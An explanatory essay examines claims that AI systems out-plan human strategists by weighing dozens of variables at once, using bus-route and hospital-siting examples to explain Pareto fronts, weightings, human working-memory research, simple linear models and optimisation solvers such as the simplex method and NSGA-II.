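# Whether AI systems outperform human strategists at multi-objective optimisation, and how to judge the claim that they optimise dozens of variables at once

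## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Multi-objective optimisation is the search for good plans when two or more goals conflict, as when a town wants its buses to be cheap and also to reach everyone. Planners in industry, government and the armed forces have used computers for it for decades. Some writers on business, war and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) make a broader claim, that AI systems plan better than human strategists because they can weigh dozens of variables at once, while a person can hold only a few in mind. These writers do not all mean the same thing by it.

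The bluntest version of the claim comes from Satalia, a company that builds optimisation systems. Its *How will AI help businesses with complex decision-making in the future?* puts the human limit at "up to four variables or factors at the same time" and says that "AI can handle thousands of dimensions simultaneously". Felipe Csaszar, who teaches strategy at the University of Michigan, makes a more careful case in a printed debate, Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues' *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026). He argues that AI allows planners to use models with a complexity "far beyond what human cognition can manage".

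Military writers tend to write about speed and attention. M.L.R. Smith writes in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) that machines can increasingly gather, compare and generate courses of action "at speeds and scales that substantially exceed unaided human performance". Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) draws on computer war games, where an AI player can take in the whole map while a human player attends to one part of it.

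Writing on superintelligence starts with the limits of human working memory. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that human working memory holds "no more than some four or five chunks of information" and that digital minds could have larger working memories. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala had already argued in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) that extra parallel computing power might let a digital mind consider more things in a single decision.

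It is hard to find anyone who claims the literal number, "dozens". The closest example is addshortcut's newsletter *Three Factors Won't Cut It*, which recommends AI for personal decisions with 30 variables. Nobody who makes the claim appears to support it with the obvious experiment, in which people and machines plan the same thing as the number of variables increases. Satalia gives no source for either of its figures. Bostrom footnotes the human figure, but warns that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's would be misleading. Sotala relies on a correlation between brain size and intelligence, and applies it to hypothetical minds.

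Csaszar cites another kind of evidence, a study in which experienced investors rated business plans from a language model (an AI system that learns from text, such as Claude or GPT) above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up accelerator. This does compare AI with people, but on how good the plans looked to investors, not on how many variables went into them. *Strategizing with AI*, a Fortune column written mostly by people who work at Boston Consulting Group, describes one client, a life insurer, for which a simulation with language models produced three of the same recommendations as the human workshops and added two new ones. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it can hardly show that the simulation planned better than the workshops did.

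None of this makes the claim false, but it does leave open what one would have to measure.

### Four bus plans

Suppose a town runs five bus routes and must decide how many buses an hour to send down each. Those five numbers are its decision variables, the quantities the planner can set. The town has two objectives, quantities it wants to raise or lower: yearly cost, which should be low, and coverage, the share of residents who live near a regular service, which should be high. It also has a constraint, a condition that a plan must meet to be allowed at all: a bus must stop at the hospital every half hour. Four plans meet the constraint. (The last three columns come into play further down.)

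| Plan | Cost (£ million a year) | Coverage (%) | Score if w = 3 | Score if w = 10 | Score if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 | 48 | 20 | −20 |
| B | 5 | 75 | 60 | 25 | −25 |
| C | 6 | 70 | 52 | 10 | −50 |
| D | 8 | 90 | 66 | 10 | −70 |

Plan B costs less than plan C and reaches more people, so a town that cares only about cost and coverage has no reason to pick C. Switching between any two of plans A, B and D improves one objective and worsens the other. Each of these three plans is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Their results (£4 million and 60%, £5 million and 75%, £8 million and 90%) make up the Pareto front.

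To get from the front to a decision the town needs a weighting, a rule that turns several objectives into one score by fixing how much each counts. A simple one is

score = coverage − w × cost,

where w is the number of percentage points of coverage the town would give up to save £1 million. If w is below 5, plan D scores highest. Between 5 and 15 it is plan B, and above 15 it is plan A. Plan C never wins, whatever w is. So calculation alone can throw out plan C, but nothing in the costs or the coverage figures says what w ought to be. That depends on how much the townspeople care about the residents whom a cheaper plan would leave without a bus.

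Weighted scores of this kind can also miss Pareto-optimal plans. A plan E that costs £7 million and covers 80% would be Pareto-optimal, since every cheaper plan covers less and the only plan that covers more costs more. But E would outscore B only when w is under 2.5, and outscore D only when w is over 10, so no value of w selects it. A planner who looked only at the top score would never learn that E existed, which is one reason to ask for the whole front.

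### What "dozens of variables" could mean

The number of variables in the bus problem depends on what one counts. The town can set five things and has two goals, and perhaps several hundred facts bear on the answer, such as where people live, what fuel costs and when the schools close. Each of these can legitimately be called a "variable", so a claim about "dozens of variables at once" could be about any of them.

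Satalia's own example of setting decision variables is a firm that must allocate 60 consultants across 60 client projects, which involves sixty choices and 60 to the power of 60 possible combinations. A problem can also have many combinations but few variables, though the two are easy to confuse. Csaszar writes of AI systems that could evaluate millions of pairings of a business model with a market, but that search has only two decision variables. Screening thousands of companies for a takeover involves only one decision variable.

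The claim can also mean that AI takes many facts into account. The software vendor delight.ai says in *AI decision-making* that AI "weighs hundreds of variables simultaneously" to pick the action most likely to succeed, where the variables are pieces of input data. Scharre's point about the whole map is a claim of the same kind. But putting a fact into a system does not guarantee that it affects the output. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave seven common business dilemmas to ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. The models mostly chose the fashionable option, favouring differentiation over commoditisation and the long term over the short term, even when the company varied. A fair test would therefore change one fact at a time and check whether the plan changes when it should.

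The most demanding reading of the claim is that AI systems can trade off dozens of conflicting objectives, which is probably what people have in mind when they imagine an AI running a ministry. The published examples tend to have far fewer. Cognizant (2022), a technology company, described a system that compared many packages of pandemic measures, but its Pareto front covered only two objectives, the spread of the disease and the damage to the economy. The newsletter with the 30 variables comes closer, since some of them are things a person wants from a job or a house, but the user rates how much each one matters on a scale of 1 to 10.

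This reading differs in kind for a mathematical reason. If two plans are picked at random, and the objectives are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one plan beats the other on all m objectives is 2 × (1/2)^m. With two objectives that is one half, so comparing plans eliminates many of them. With 24 it is about one in eight million, and practically every plan is Pareto-optimal. Real objectives overlap, which weakens the effect. Still, as the number of objectives grows, searching for unbeaten plans rules out fewer of them, and the choice depends more on how the objectives are weighted.

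A system can handle many decision variables well and still do badly on objectives it wasn't given. A large audit firm asked Satalia for a way to allocate 5,000 auditors, hoping to raise utilisation (roughly, the share of their time spent on paid work) by 2%. The algorithm, which had thousands of decision variables but only this one objective, raised it by 12%. It also sent employees on longer drives, gave clients less consistent service and left less time for training. Satalia rebalanced the system across the firm's other measures only after people had noticed the damage and decided that it mattered. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, raises the same worry about war planning. It cites as a precedent Robert McNamara's "body count" in Vietnam, a number that staffs could pursue while the war went badly.

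### Three kinds of machine under one name

The systems in these examples have little in common beyond being called "AI". The auditors' schedule came from a solver, which in this reference means conventional software that searches for the best plan in a problem that someone has written out as mathematics. The person who writes the problem chooses the decision variables, the objectives and the constraints. Satalia credits scheduling and routing to optimisation algorithms, "what old-schoolers used to call operations research", and says they handle such problems far more efficiently than machine learning does. The most confident statement of the claim about AI therefore rests in good part on a technology much older than ChatGPT.

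Scharre's examples are mostly agents that learn a single game by playing against themselves an enormous number of times. AlphaZero learned chess this way, without records of human games. These agents can play superbly and find strategies nobody taught them, but their skill is largely confined to the game they learned. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the battle game Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against players on the internet. Yet whenever the game's developer added characters or items, OpenAI's researchers had to adapt the model by hand. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, cites how quickly AI overtook people at board games as a reason to expect it to surpass them in economic and military capacities too. That may be right, but the game results alone cannot establish it, because people had already fixed the rules and defined what counted as winning.

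Language models are the most flexible of these systems. They can propose a plan for a problem described in ordinary words rather than mathematics. With tools, they can also write a program, call a solver, run a simulation, check the result and try again. Csaszar expects strategy to come from systems of this sort, with language models as components "much as transistors are components in complex circuits", and calls the idea of a chief executive asking a chatbot what to do a caricature. If a language model turns the town's bus problem into mathematics and hands it to a solver, the solver weighs the variables and the model does the arguably harder job of working out what the problem is. A language model that answers in prose without tools has to do both jobs itself, so the success of a model with a solver is little evidence that a model alone would succeed.

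### Who counts as a strategist

Definitions of strategy vary, and the choice of definition affects the verdict. Csaszar defines strategy as "choosing present actions that create superior future value". Smith defines it as working out how ends relate to means, for political purposes, when other parties respond and much is uncertain. The economist Eric Van den Steen, whose work the Rotman School of Management summarises, calls a strategy "the smallest set of choices that provides enough guidance to align other decisions". Van den Steen's definition is hard to reconcile with judging strategists by how many variables they handle, because it implies that a good strategist finds the few choices that settle the rest, and that someone who needs to consider sixty at once may not have found the strategy yet.

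Here, a strategist is a person or group that decides which objectives to pursue and how to weigh them, and makes the few choices that guide the others, while other people react and the outcome is uncertain. This is a wider job than optimisation. Csaszar seems to agree. In an interview with Olenick (2026), in *At Michigan Ross, Training Students To Leverage Increased Cognition*, he compared AI to a consulting firm, which supplies alternatives while managers still have to select, implement and take the risk. He also concedes that strategy has so far been largely impossible to verify, with no equivalent of a win or loss in chess. Teppo Felin, on the other side of the published debate, holds that AI cannot do strategy at all, because it recombines past patterns and strategy needs new causal theories. That disagreement is serious, but it is about novelty and does not depend on the number of variables.

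"Better than humans" needs the same care, because the humans may be ordinary players, like most of OpenAI Five's opponents on the internet, or among the best in the world, like Lee Sedol, who lost to the Go program AlphaGo. They may also be organisations, such as a finance ministry or a general staff, which divide the work, keep records and own software. Sotala discusses the argument that such organisations are already agents more powerful than any individual, and replies that they grow less efficient with size and that small interest groups can capture their goals. Even a strategist working alone rarely relies on memory alone. On the podcast Thriving on Overload (2026), Csaszar described the standard frameworks of business strategy as representations outside the mind that help people decide. Comparing an AI system with an unaided person therefore overstates the system's advantage.

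The LessWrong essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* sets the highest bar. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". The relevant skills are those of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, and the essay counts action as well as advice. A clever agent on a laptop would qualify only if it had the resources to rival such groups. One reader objected that the bar moves because the best groups will use AI themselves. The author granted that people might stay ahead this way but did not count on it, since AI systems could adopt many of the same aids.

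A reader judging such a claim should first check what the writer is counting (decision variables, facts or objectives), then which kind of system did the work and who supplied the weighting. The next things to check are whether the people it was compared with were average, expert or the best organised group available, what tools and time they had, and whether anyone scored both sides on the same task.

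## Choose the right human comparison

People who claim that AI plans better because it weighs more variables usually add that humans can handle only about four. That figure comes from experiments on individuals solving unfamiliar puzzles. The experiments are informative, but what they measured needs careful description, and the participants were not doing what a strategist does.

### Remembering things and relating them

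*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) reports the experiment closest to the claim. The experiment tested how many interacting variables a person can understand at once. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. A cut in bus fares might increase passenger numbers more on wet days than on dry ones, which is a two-way interaction. If that difference is larger on routes that serve students, the interaction is three-way, and if it is larger still during term time, four-way. The researchers chose interactions because people can't easily break them into smaller problems to solve one by one.

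The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports an experiment in which 30 academics had to complete a description of an interaction so that it matched bar graphs shown beside it. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the academics did no better than chance. A typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Satalia's "up to four variables or factors" may well come from this result.

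Thirty academics is a small sample, and the exact limit depends partly on what is counted. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, had already proposed a "soft limit" of one relation among four things, but they included the outcome among the four, while the bar-graph study counted only the factors. In their example, money, hunger and the importance of the occasion all modify one another's effects on the choice of restaurant, which makes three factors and one outcome.

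People often confuse this limit with a better-known one on memory. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. Miller also noticed that the span depends more on the number of chunks, groups that a person already knows as single units, than on the amount of information in them. In 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four chunks, and his later summary, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives three to five for young adults. The two estimates are closer than they look. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates Miller's with seven unrelated digits and Cowan's with 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks to someone who recognises the groups. The same paper cites measurements of about eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, and only one or two for pictures of shaded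 cubes. Some researchers doubt that there is a fixed number. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival theory in which people can store any number of items, but remember the others less precisely with each one they add.

Storing items is a different task from relating them. Halford and colleagues give the example of adding 79 and 86 in one's head. A person can set the partial result aside, but must use the 9 and the 6 together to get 15. They also borrow a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? There is almost nothing to remember, but the puzzle is maddening because each part makes sense only in relation to the others. On paper, it can be solved one step at a time. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

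The two limits may still share a cause. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word. With longer lists they made more errors, mostly by giving another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went.

Neither limit is a limit on how many decision variables a person can set. If a plan's cost is the sum of sixty bills, anyone can add the bills one at a time without thinking about more than two numbers at once. So comparing four interacting variables for a person with thousands of decision variables for a machine compares two different quantities. The machine has a real advantage when the choices constrain one another, as when putting a consultant on one project takes that consultant away from another. But that advantage depends on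 how the variables are connected, which is hard to tell from their number alone.

### Ten years as mayor of Lohhausen

Bar graphs are a poor stand-in for governing, where the variables change over time and nobody can see all of them. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues tried to simulate governing more realistically with Lohhausen, a town of more than 2,000 linked variables. Students played the mayor for ten simulated years. Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, reports that they played over eight two-hour sessions, controlled matters such as taxes and housing policy, and received a deliberately vague instruction to make sure the town would prosper. They had to ask the experimenter for every fact they wanted.

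Some of the mayors did rather well. In a lecture on the results, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity"), Dörner (1983) compared the most and least successful. The unsuccessful mayors ran the town like a repair service, taking up whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropping it when another looked worse. They jumped between topics or got lost in details, and they made isolated decisions. The successful mayors worked out what they wanted and kept to it. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions than the others. They also backed each main decision with several supporting ones.

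Dörner reported that neither intelligence nor educational background explained the difference. Buchner found the later evidence on intelligence much less clear, and pointed out that measures of success in such simulations can be arbitrary. Failure may also have caused some of the topic-hopping, because a mayor whose town is in trouble has more emergencies to deal with. Still, the successful mayors are hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot manage more than four variables, since they governed a system with 2,000, presumably by finding the few that mattered most at the time.

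The mistakes in these simulations often involve only a few variables. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, watched students and managers play three of them and catalogued 24 kinds of error. In one simulation the players advise the Moros, a cattle-herding people in the Sahel. One team reasoned that the Moros slaughtered 150 cattle a year and that herds grew by 25%, so 1,000 animals would be plenty because they would produce 250 more. The team sold the rest, forgetting that young cattle do not breed yet, that sleeping sickness kills some of the herd and that a growing population eats more. The herd shrank steeply, and the team had to buy cattle to get back to the 2,800 or so that the Moros needed. Players of the beer game, a supply-chain exercise, make a related mistake about delays.

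The cattle calculation was simple enough to do by hand, so a larger working memory might not have helped the team. The team needed to ask what else affected the herd. Other groups had the opposite problem and spent 90 minutes of a three-hour session gathering information before making their first decision. Dörner and Güss suspect that many such errors come from a wish to feel competent. That is plausible, but they did not measure how common each error was, or whether managers made fewer errors than students.

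Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, cite an experiment in which people's solutions got worse as the number of causal links in a simulated system increased. Testing the claim about AI would require running the same experiment on AI systems as well.

### How many facts an expert uses

A different line of research looks at how many facts actually influence an expert's judgement. In a policy-capturing study, researchers show an expert a series of cases, all described by the same cues, such as a patient's symptoms. They record the expert's judgement of each case and use regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements:

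judgement = b₀ + b₁ × cue 1 + b₂ × cue 2 + … + error.

A cue whose weight is close to zero made little difference, whatever the expert may say about it.

These studies usually find that a few cues account for most of the decision. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) reviews several of them. Among 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe a drug based on eight symptoms, the average number of symptoms with a statistically significant weight was 2.4. Among 32 physicians given 13 cues, the average was about four. People also tend to report using more cues than the regression detects.

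Beckstead argues, however, that researchers have counted cues badly. A small study can easily miss a cue that the expert did use, and a stricter test finds fewer cues. Applying the strictest threshold to the same judgements lowers the psychiatrists' average from 2.4 cues to 1.0. In another study, seven livestock judges rated pigs for breeding. They appeared to use an average of 10.1 cues out of 11 when they worked from written descriptions, and 0.9 when they worked from photographs. But the researchers had collected 128 judgements from each judge on the descriptions and only 16 on the photographs. In 35 of the 77 combinations of judge and cue, the cue's estimated effect was larger with the photographs.

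So experts often rely on a few facts, but there is no good evidence that four is the limit. The livestock judges' ratings reflected around ten. That is compatible with the bar-graph result, because a judge can adjust a rating up or down for each fact without working out how all ten interact.

### When a simple sum beats the expert

Experts may take in many facts and still combine them badly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected comparisons between expert judgement and simple weighted sums, including sums that weight every cue equally.

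Suppose the bus town wants to predict which of three possible new routes will attract the most passengers. It picks three cues: residents nearby, jobs nearby and the share of households with a car, which should count against a route. The cues have different units, so the town first converts each figure to its distance from the average of its existing routes, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread). The brackets below show those distances, with the sign reversed for cars.

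| Route | Residents nearby | Jobs nearby | Households with a car | Sum, equal weights | Sum, residents counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11,000 (+1.5) | 2,000 (−1) | 65% (−0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Q | 9,000 (+0.5) | 4,000 (+1) | 55% (+0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| R | 7,000 (−0.5) | 4,500 (+1.5) | 60% (0) | 1 | 0.5 |

A councillor struck by the 11,000 residents might well favour P. Q comes out ahead on the sum, and still does when residents count double. P overtakes Q only if residents count more than three times as much as each of the other cues. The order of P and R does change, so weights matter, but a rough guess at them is often good enough. In a more general example from Dawes, X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, yet the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

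The figures below, from the real comparisons, are correlations with what eventually happened, so 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be useless.

| Prediction | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 80 students in Illinois as judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
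| The same grades, 41 students in Oregon as judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, an Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. They also beat regression in three of the four cases, because regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each cue before its weights are reliable. The margins over the human judges call for some caution, though, because two of the widest come from students, who had little expertise in predicting grades, and the committee's 0.19 rests on only 23 applicants. The average clinical psychologist lost to equal weights by much less, and five of the 29 beat equal weights. In a study of bankruptcy, loan officers classified 74% of firms correctly on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Nine of the 43 officers did better than the ratio.

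Dawes still saw a role for experts. He argued that people are good at choosing the variables and knowing whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients would live, but a regression on the details the same doctors had recorded did.

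Dawes's longest example has conflicting objectives. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The two sides argued about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not harming bystanders. Ballistics experts rated every bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on a weighting, so the researchers counted the three equally. The winning bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. Only eight of the bullets were Pareto-optimal on stopping power and harm.

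In the bus example, the town can eventually test its equal weights by counting passengers. Denver's equal weights were instead a policy choice, like the w in the four bus plans.

This weakens a common kind of evidence for AI, that a system beat experts who relied on their own judgement. The system may have done no more than people could do with pencil arithmetic in the 1970s. Researchers can check by testing how well a simple weighted sum does on the same task.

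### What people do about their limits

The people in these experiments mostly worked without the aids that planners normally use. Even without aids, people can work around the limits in two ways that Halford and colleagues describe. They can split a problem into parts and solve them in turn, as with the puzzle about Friday, or they can combine several variables into one. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates the second with speed, which is distance divided by time but which a driver reads as a single number on a dial. This gives the driver less to keep track of, but the driver cannot see from the dial how a longer journey time would change the speed. Similarly, a minister who follows "the waiting list" as one number has less to keep track of, but cannot see from that number how the variables behind it would change it.

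Experience helps people choose what to look at. Dawes cites chess research in which grandmasters considered no more moves than lesser experts did, but knew which ones were worth considering. That fits Van den Steen's idea of strategy as a small set of choices that guides the rest.

Human strategists also use aids such as paper, spreadsheets, solvers and other people. In a finance ministry, departments submit bids, economists run forecasts, lawyers check what the law allows, and the minister chooses among a few worked-out options. An AI system in a comparison often has written records and software too. If it beats one person working without such aids, the result reflects differences in equipment as well as in planning ability.

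People can plan badly even with tools and colleagues to help them. Geogantzas (1990), in *Cognitive Biases, Modeling and Performance*, had 118 graduate business students run simulated international conglomerates in 24 teams. The strategic models the teams chose affected their results, and poor performers chose models that reinforced their blind spots. One of Dörner and Güss's teams, running a simulated chocolate company, advertised its products as modern and kept doing so after its own market research showed that customers did not care about modernity. Dörner and Güss suggest that the team may have been tired of the subject or keen to preserve harmony.

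The unaided person is the right comparison in some situations. Halford had in mind people who coordinate fire-fighting, who must decide within minutes and may have no time to consult anybody. If an AI system makes better decisions than a commander under those conditions, that matters a great deal. But strategy is slower work, which people usually do with help.

### From the weakest opponent to the strongest

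The possible human baselines run roughly in this order.

| Human baseline | What it would mean if an AI system won |
|---|---|
| Newcomers without tools | The system is better than a beginner |
| Experts using only their own judgement | It combines facts better than intuition does, which a simple sum might also do |
| Experts with paper, time and a simple formula | It adds something beyond consistent arithmetic |
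| Experts with spreadsheets, solvers and someone who can program them | It adds something beyond existing software |
| A team of such experts with its usual data, budget and deadlines | It can rival an ordinary planning department on that task |
| The best organisation in the field, working as it normally does | It outperforms the best human strategists on that task |

The order is only approximate. The chocolate company case suggests that a team can do worse than a sensible individual, and Dawes's figures suggest that an average expert with a formula would beat most experts without one.

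A claim about human strategists should be tested against, at minimum, experts using solvers, because firms and ministries can already hire them. Once the best organisations use AI themselves, the comparison should be between the AI system alone and the AI system working with people. The results should also report time and cost. A system that matches a planning department in an afternoon for a few hundred pounds has not outperformed it, but would still be useful to many towns.

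## Check what ordinary optimisation software already does

Software that handles far more variables than a person can is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the late 1940s, George Dantzig and others developed the simplex method, the first successful way to solve large planning problems by calculation, and commercial solvers still use it. Anyone who credits a newer AI system with weighing many variables should therefore know what the older software can do. That software has more difficulty with many objectives than with many variables.

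### Linear programming

A linear programme is a planning problem in which everything grows in proportion, so that twice as many buses carry twice as many passengers and need twice as many drivers. Suppose the bus town has 8 buses and 15 drivers to share between two routes. A bus on the hill route carries 400 passengers a day and needs three drivers. A bus on the river route carries 300 and needs one. With x buses on the hill route and y on the river route, the problem is to

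maximise 400x + 300y

subject to x + y ≤ 8 (buses) and 3x + y ≤ 15 (drivers), with neither x nor y below zero.

On a graph, the plans that meet these constraints fill a four-sided shape with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (3.5, 4.5) and (0, 8). Passenger numbers change at a steady rate in any direction, so no plan inside the shape can beat the best corner, and the simplex method checks only corners. It might start at (0, 0), with no passengers, then move along an edge to (5, 0), with 2,000, and then to (3.5, 4.5), with 2,750. The next corner, (0, 8), would carry only 2,400, so the method stops. This is safe because the shape has no dents, so a corner that beats its neighbours also beats every other plan.

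With a thousand variables the shape has a thousand dimensions, but the procedure is the same. Interior-point methods, a breakthrough of the 1980s, cut through the middle of the shape instead of following its edges. On the very largest problems, the simplex method often needs too many steps, and interior-point methods run out of memory. A newer family of methods puts a price on each scarce resource, such as drivers, then repeatedly adjusts the plan to the prices and the prices to the plan until both settle. Each step takes little computation, and many processors can share the work.

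Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, tested a solver of this newer kind on eleven very large problems. It solved eight of them to within 1% of the best possible result, each in under six days on a single machine. The largest had 1,184,557,727 variables and 162,934,799 constraints and took 21.1 hours. Its solution gives a lower limit on the length of the shortest round trip of the 100 million stars nearest to Earth, but not the route itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *D-PDLP*, spread the same kind of calculation over eight graphics processors. They solved three network problems, each with more than 126 million variables, in 8 to 29 minutes.

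Even for a solver, the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Two of the problems that Applegate and colleagues set involve locating the heat sources in a block of material. Both have 31,628,008 variables and 15,625,000 constraints. The solver finished one in 60 hours but had not finished the other after 144 hours. The unfinished problem has fewer temperature readings and more possible sources.

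### When the answer must be a whole number

The best plan for the two bus routes uses three and a half buses on one and four and a half on the other. If the town wants whole buses, the problem becomes an integer programme. Rounding up to four and five takes nine buses, more than the town has. Rounding down to three and four is allowed but carries only 2,400 passengers.

A solver instead splits the problem into two versions, one with at most three buses on the hill route and one with at least four, and solves each as a linear programme. The first gives (3, 5) and 2,700 passengers, and the second gives (4, 3) and 2,500. Both answers are whole numbers, so (3, 5) is the best plan. The fractional answer also sets an upper limit of 2,750 passengers for any whole-number plan. Solvers use such limits to discard whole branches of a problem without exploring them.

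In a large problem, the splitting can produce too many cases to work through, so solvers also add constraints that exclude fractional plans but no whole-number ones. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives an example. For each of the 3,361,795,003 pairs of bars, the software had to decide whether the tour should go directly from one to the other. The researchers first let it use half of a connection, then added restrictions step by step until every connection was fully in or out. The tour takes 178 days, and no other order of the bars would shorten the estimated walking time by even a second. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, too many to check one by one.

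Proof of this kind can take a lot of work and computing. An earlier University of Waterloo tour of 49,687 British pubs took a year and a half of work and 250 years of computer time. Most planners would accept a slightly longer tour. None of these results needed a language model, and a problem with dozens of variables is very small by comparison.

### Turning several objectives into one

Each of those problems has a single objective. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) write in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that the traditional way to handle several objectives is to convert them into one and solve the problem repeatedly with different settings. The usual conversion is a weighted sum, like the score for the bus plans, but it can miss important solutions.

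Suppose a county can build one hospital and has three possible sites. It gives each site two scores out of 10, for how easily people in each of two towns, North and South, could reach it. It weights North's score by w and South's by 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1.

| Site | North | South | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

Site B is Pareto-optimal, since A is worse for South and C is worse for North. But B always scores 4, while A scores at least 5 when w is a half or more, and C scores more than 5 when w is less than a half. So no weighting selects B, even though it is the only site that both towns can reach.

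If the county could alternate between A and C, each town would average 5 and nobody would want B. But a hospital stays where it is, so the county cannot achieve that average. The blind spot therefore matters mainly for all-or-nothing decisions. It does not arise in a linear programme, where any mix of two allowed plans is also allowed.

Other scoring rules can find B. One scores each site by its largest shortfall from a perfect 10, which is 10 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so B is best. Another method, capping, optimises one objective and sets a minimum or maximum for each of the others. If South must score at least 3, the best remaining site for North is B. No value of w could select plan E in the bus example, but capping can, because E has the highest coverage of any plan that costs at most £7 million.

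Someone still has to choose the limits, which is a value judgement much like choosing weights. Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the extra constraints can make whole-number problems considerably harder to solve.

### Searching for the whole front

Evolutionary algorithms work on a set of plans at once and are designed to spread them along the Pareto front. The best known is NSGA-II. *Large Language Model-Based Benchmarking Experiment Settings for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Pang and Ishibuchi, 2025) reports that the original NSGA-II paper had 59,630 citations by January 2025. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) sets out the algorithm's steps for plans made up of a string of yes-or-no decisions.

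1. Generate N plans at random.
2. Make N new plans from them, by swapping the opening stretch of one plan's decisions with another's and then flipping some decisions at random.
3. Put old and new plans in one pool. Those that are Pareto-optimal within the pool form the first front. Set them aside, and the plans that are now unbeaten form the second front, and so on.
4. Fill the next generation with whole fronts, best first, until one is too big for the places left.
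5. From that front keep the plans with the most space around them, then go back to step 2.

The measure of space in step 5 is the crowding distance. For each objective, the software divides the gap between a plan's two neighbours by the full range of the front, then adds up the results. The plans at either end keep their places automatically.

Suppose there is room for only three of the five bus plans. B beats C, so the first front is A, B, E and D, with A and D at the ends. B's neighbours, A and E, differ by 20 points of a 30-point range in coverage and by £3 million of a £4 million range, so B's crowding distance is 0.67 + 0.75 = 1.42. E's is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. Because B's distance is larger, B is kept along with A and D, and E is dropped.

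One run can produce many different compromises, including ones that a weighted sum would miss, but it doesn't prove that any of them is optimal. Zheng and Doerr also found a flaw in NSGA-II when there are three or more objectives. They studied a very simple problem in which every possible plan is Pareto-optimal, so the algorithm only has to collect enough different ones. They proved that it keeps missing a fixed share of the Pareto front for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if its population is several times larger than the front.

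The crowding distance causes this because it is calculated one objective at a time. In an example from Zheng and Doerr, one plan scores 100 on all four objectives. Four other plans each score 0 on one objective, 200 on another, and 99 or 101 on the remaining two. The balanced plan is very different from the others, but on every objective one of them scores 99 and another scores 101. Its crowding distance is therefore only 0.08, while each of the others has nearly 2 or more, so NSGA-II would discard the balanced plan first.

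A successor, NSGA-III, replaces the crowding distance with reference points spread evenly across the objectives. *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022) proves that NSGA-III finds the complete front of the three-objective version quickly. So this failure of one popular algorithm doesn't apply to optimisation software in general.

### Scoring a set of plans

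To compare two algorithms, or an algorithm with a person, researchers need a single number for a whole set of plans. They usually use hypervolume. They first choose a reference point that is worse than every plan on every objective. The reference point and each plan's result form opposite corners of a box, and the plan matches or beats every result in that box. The hypervolume is the total area the boxes cover, or the volume if there are more than two objectives, with overlaps counted once.

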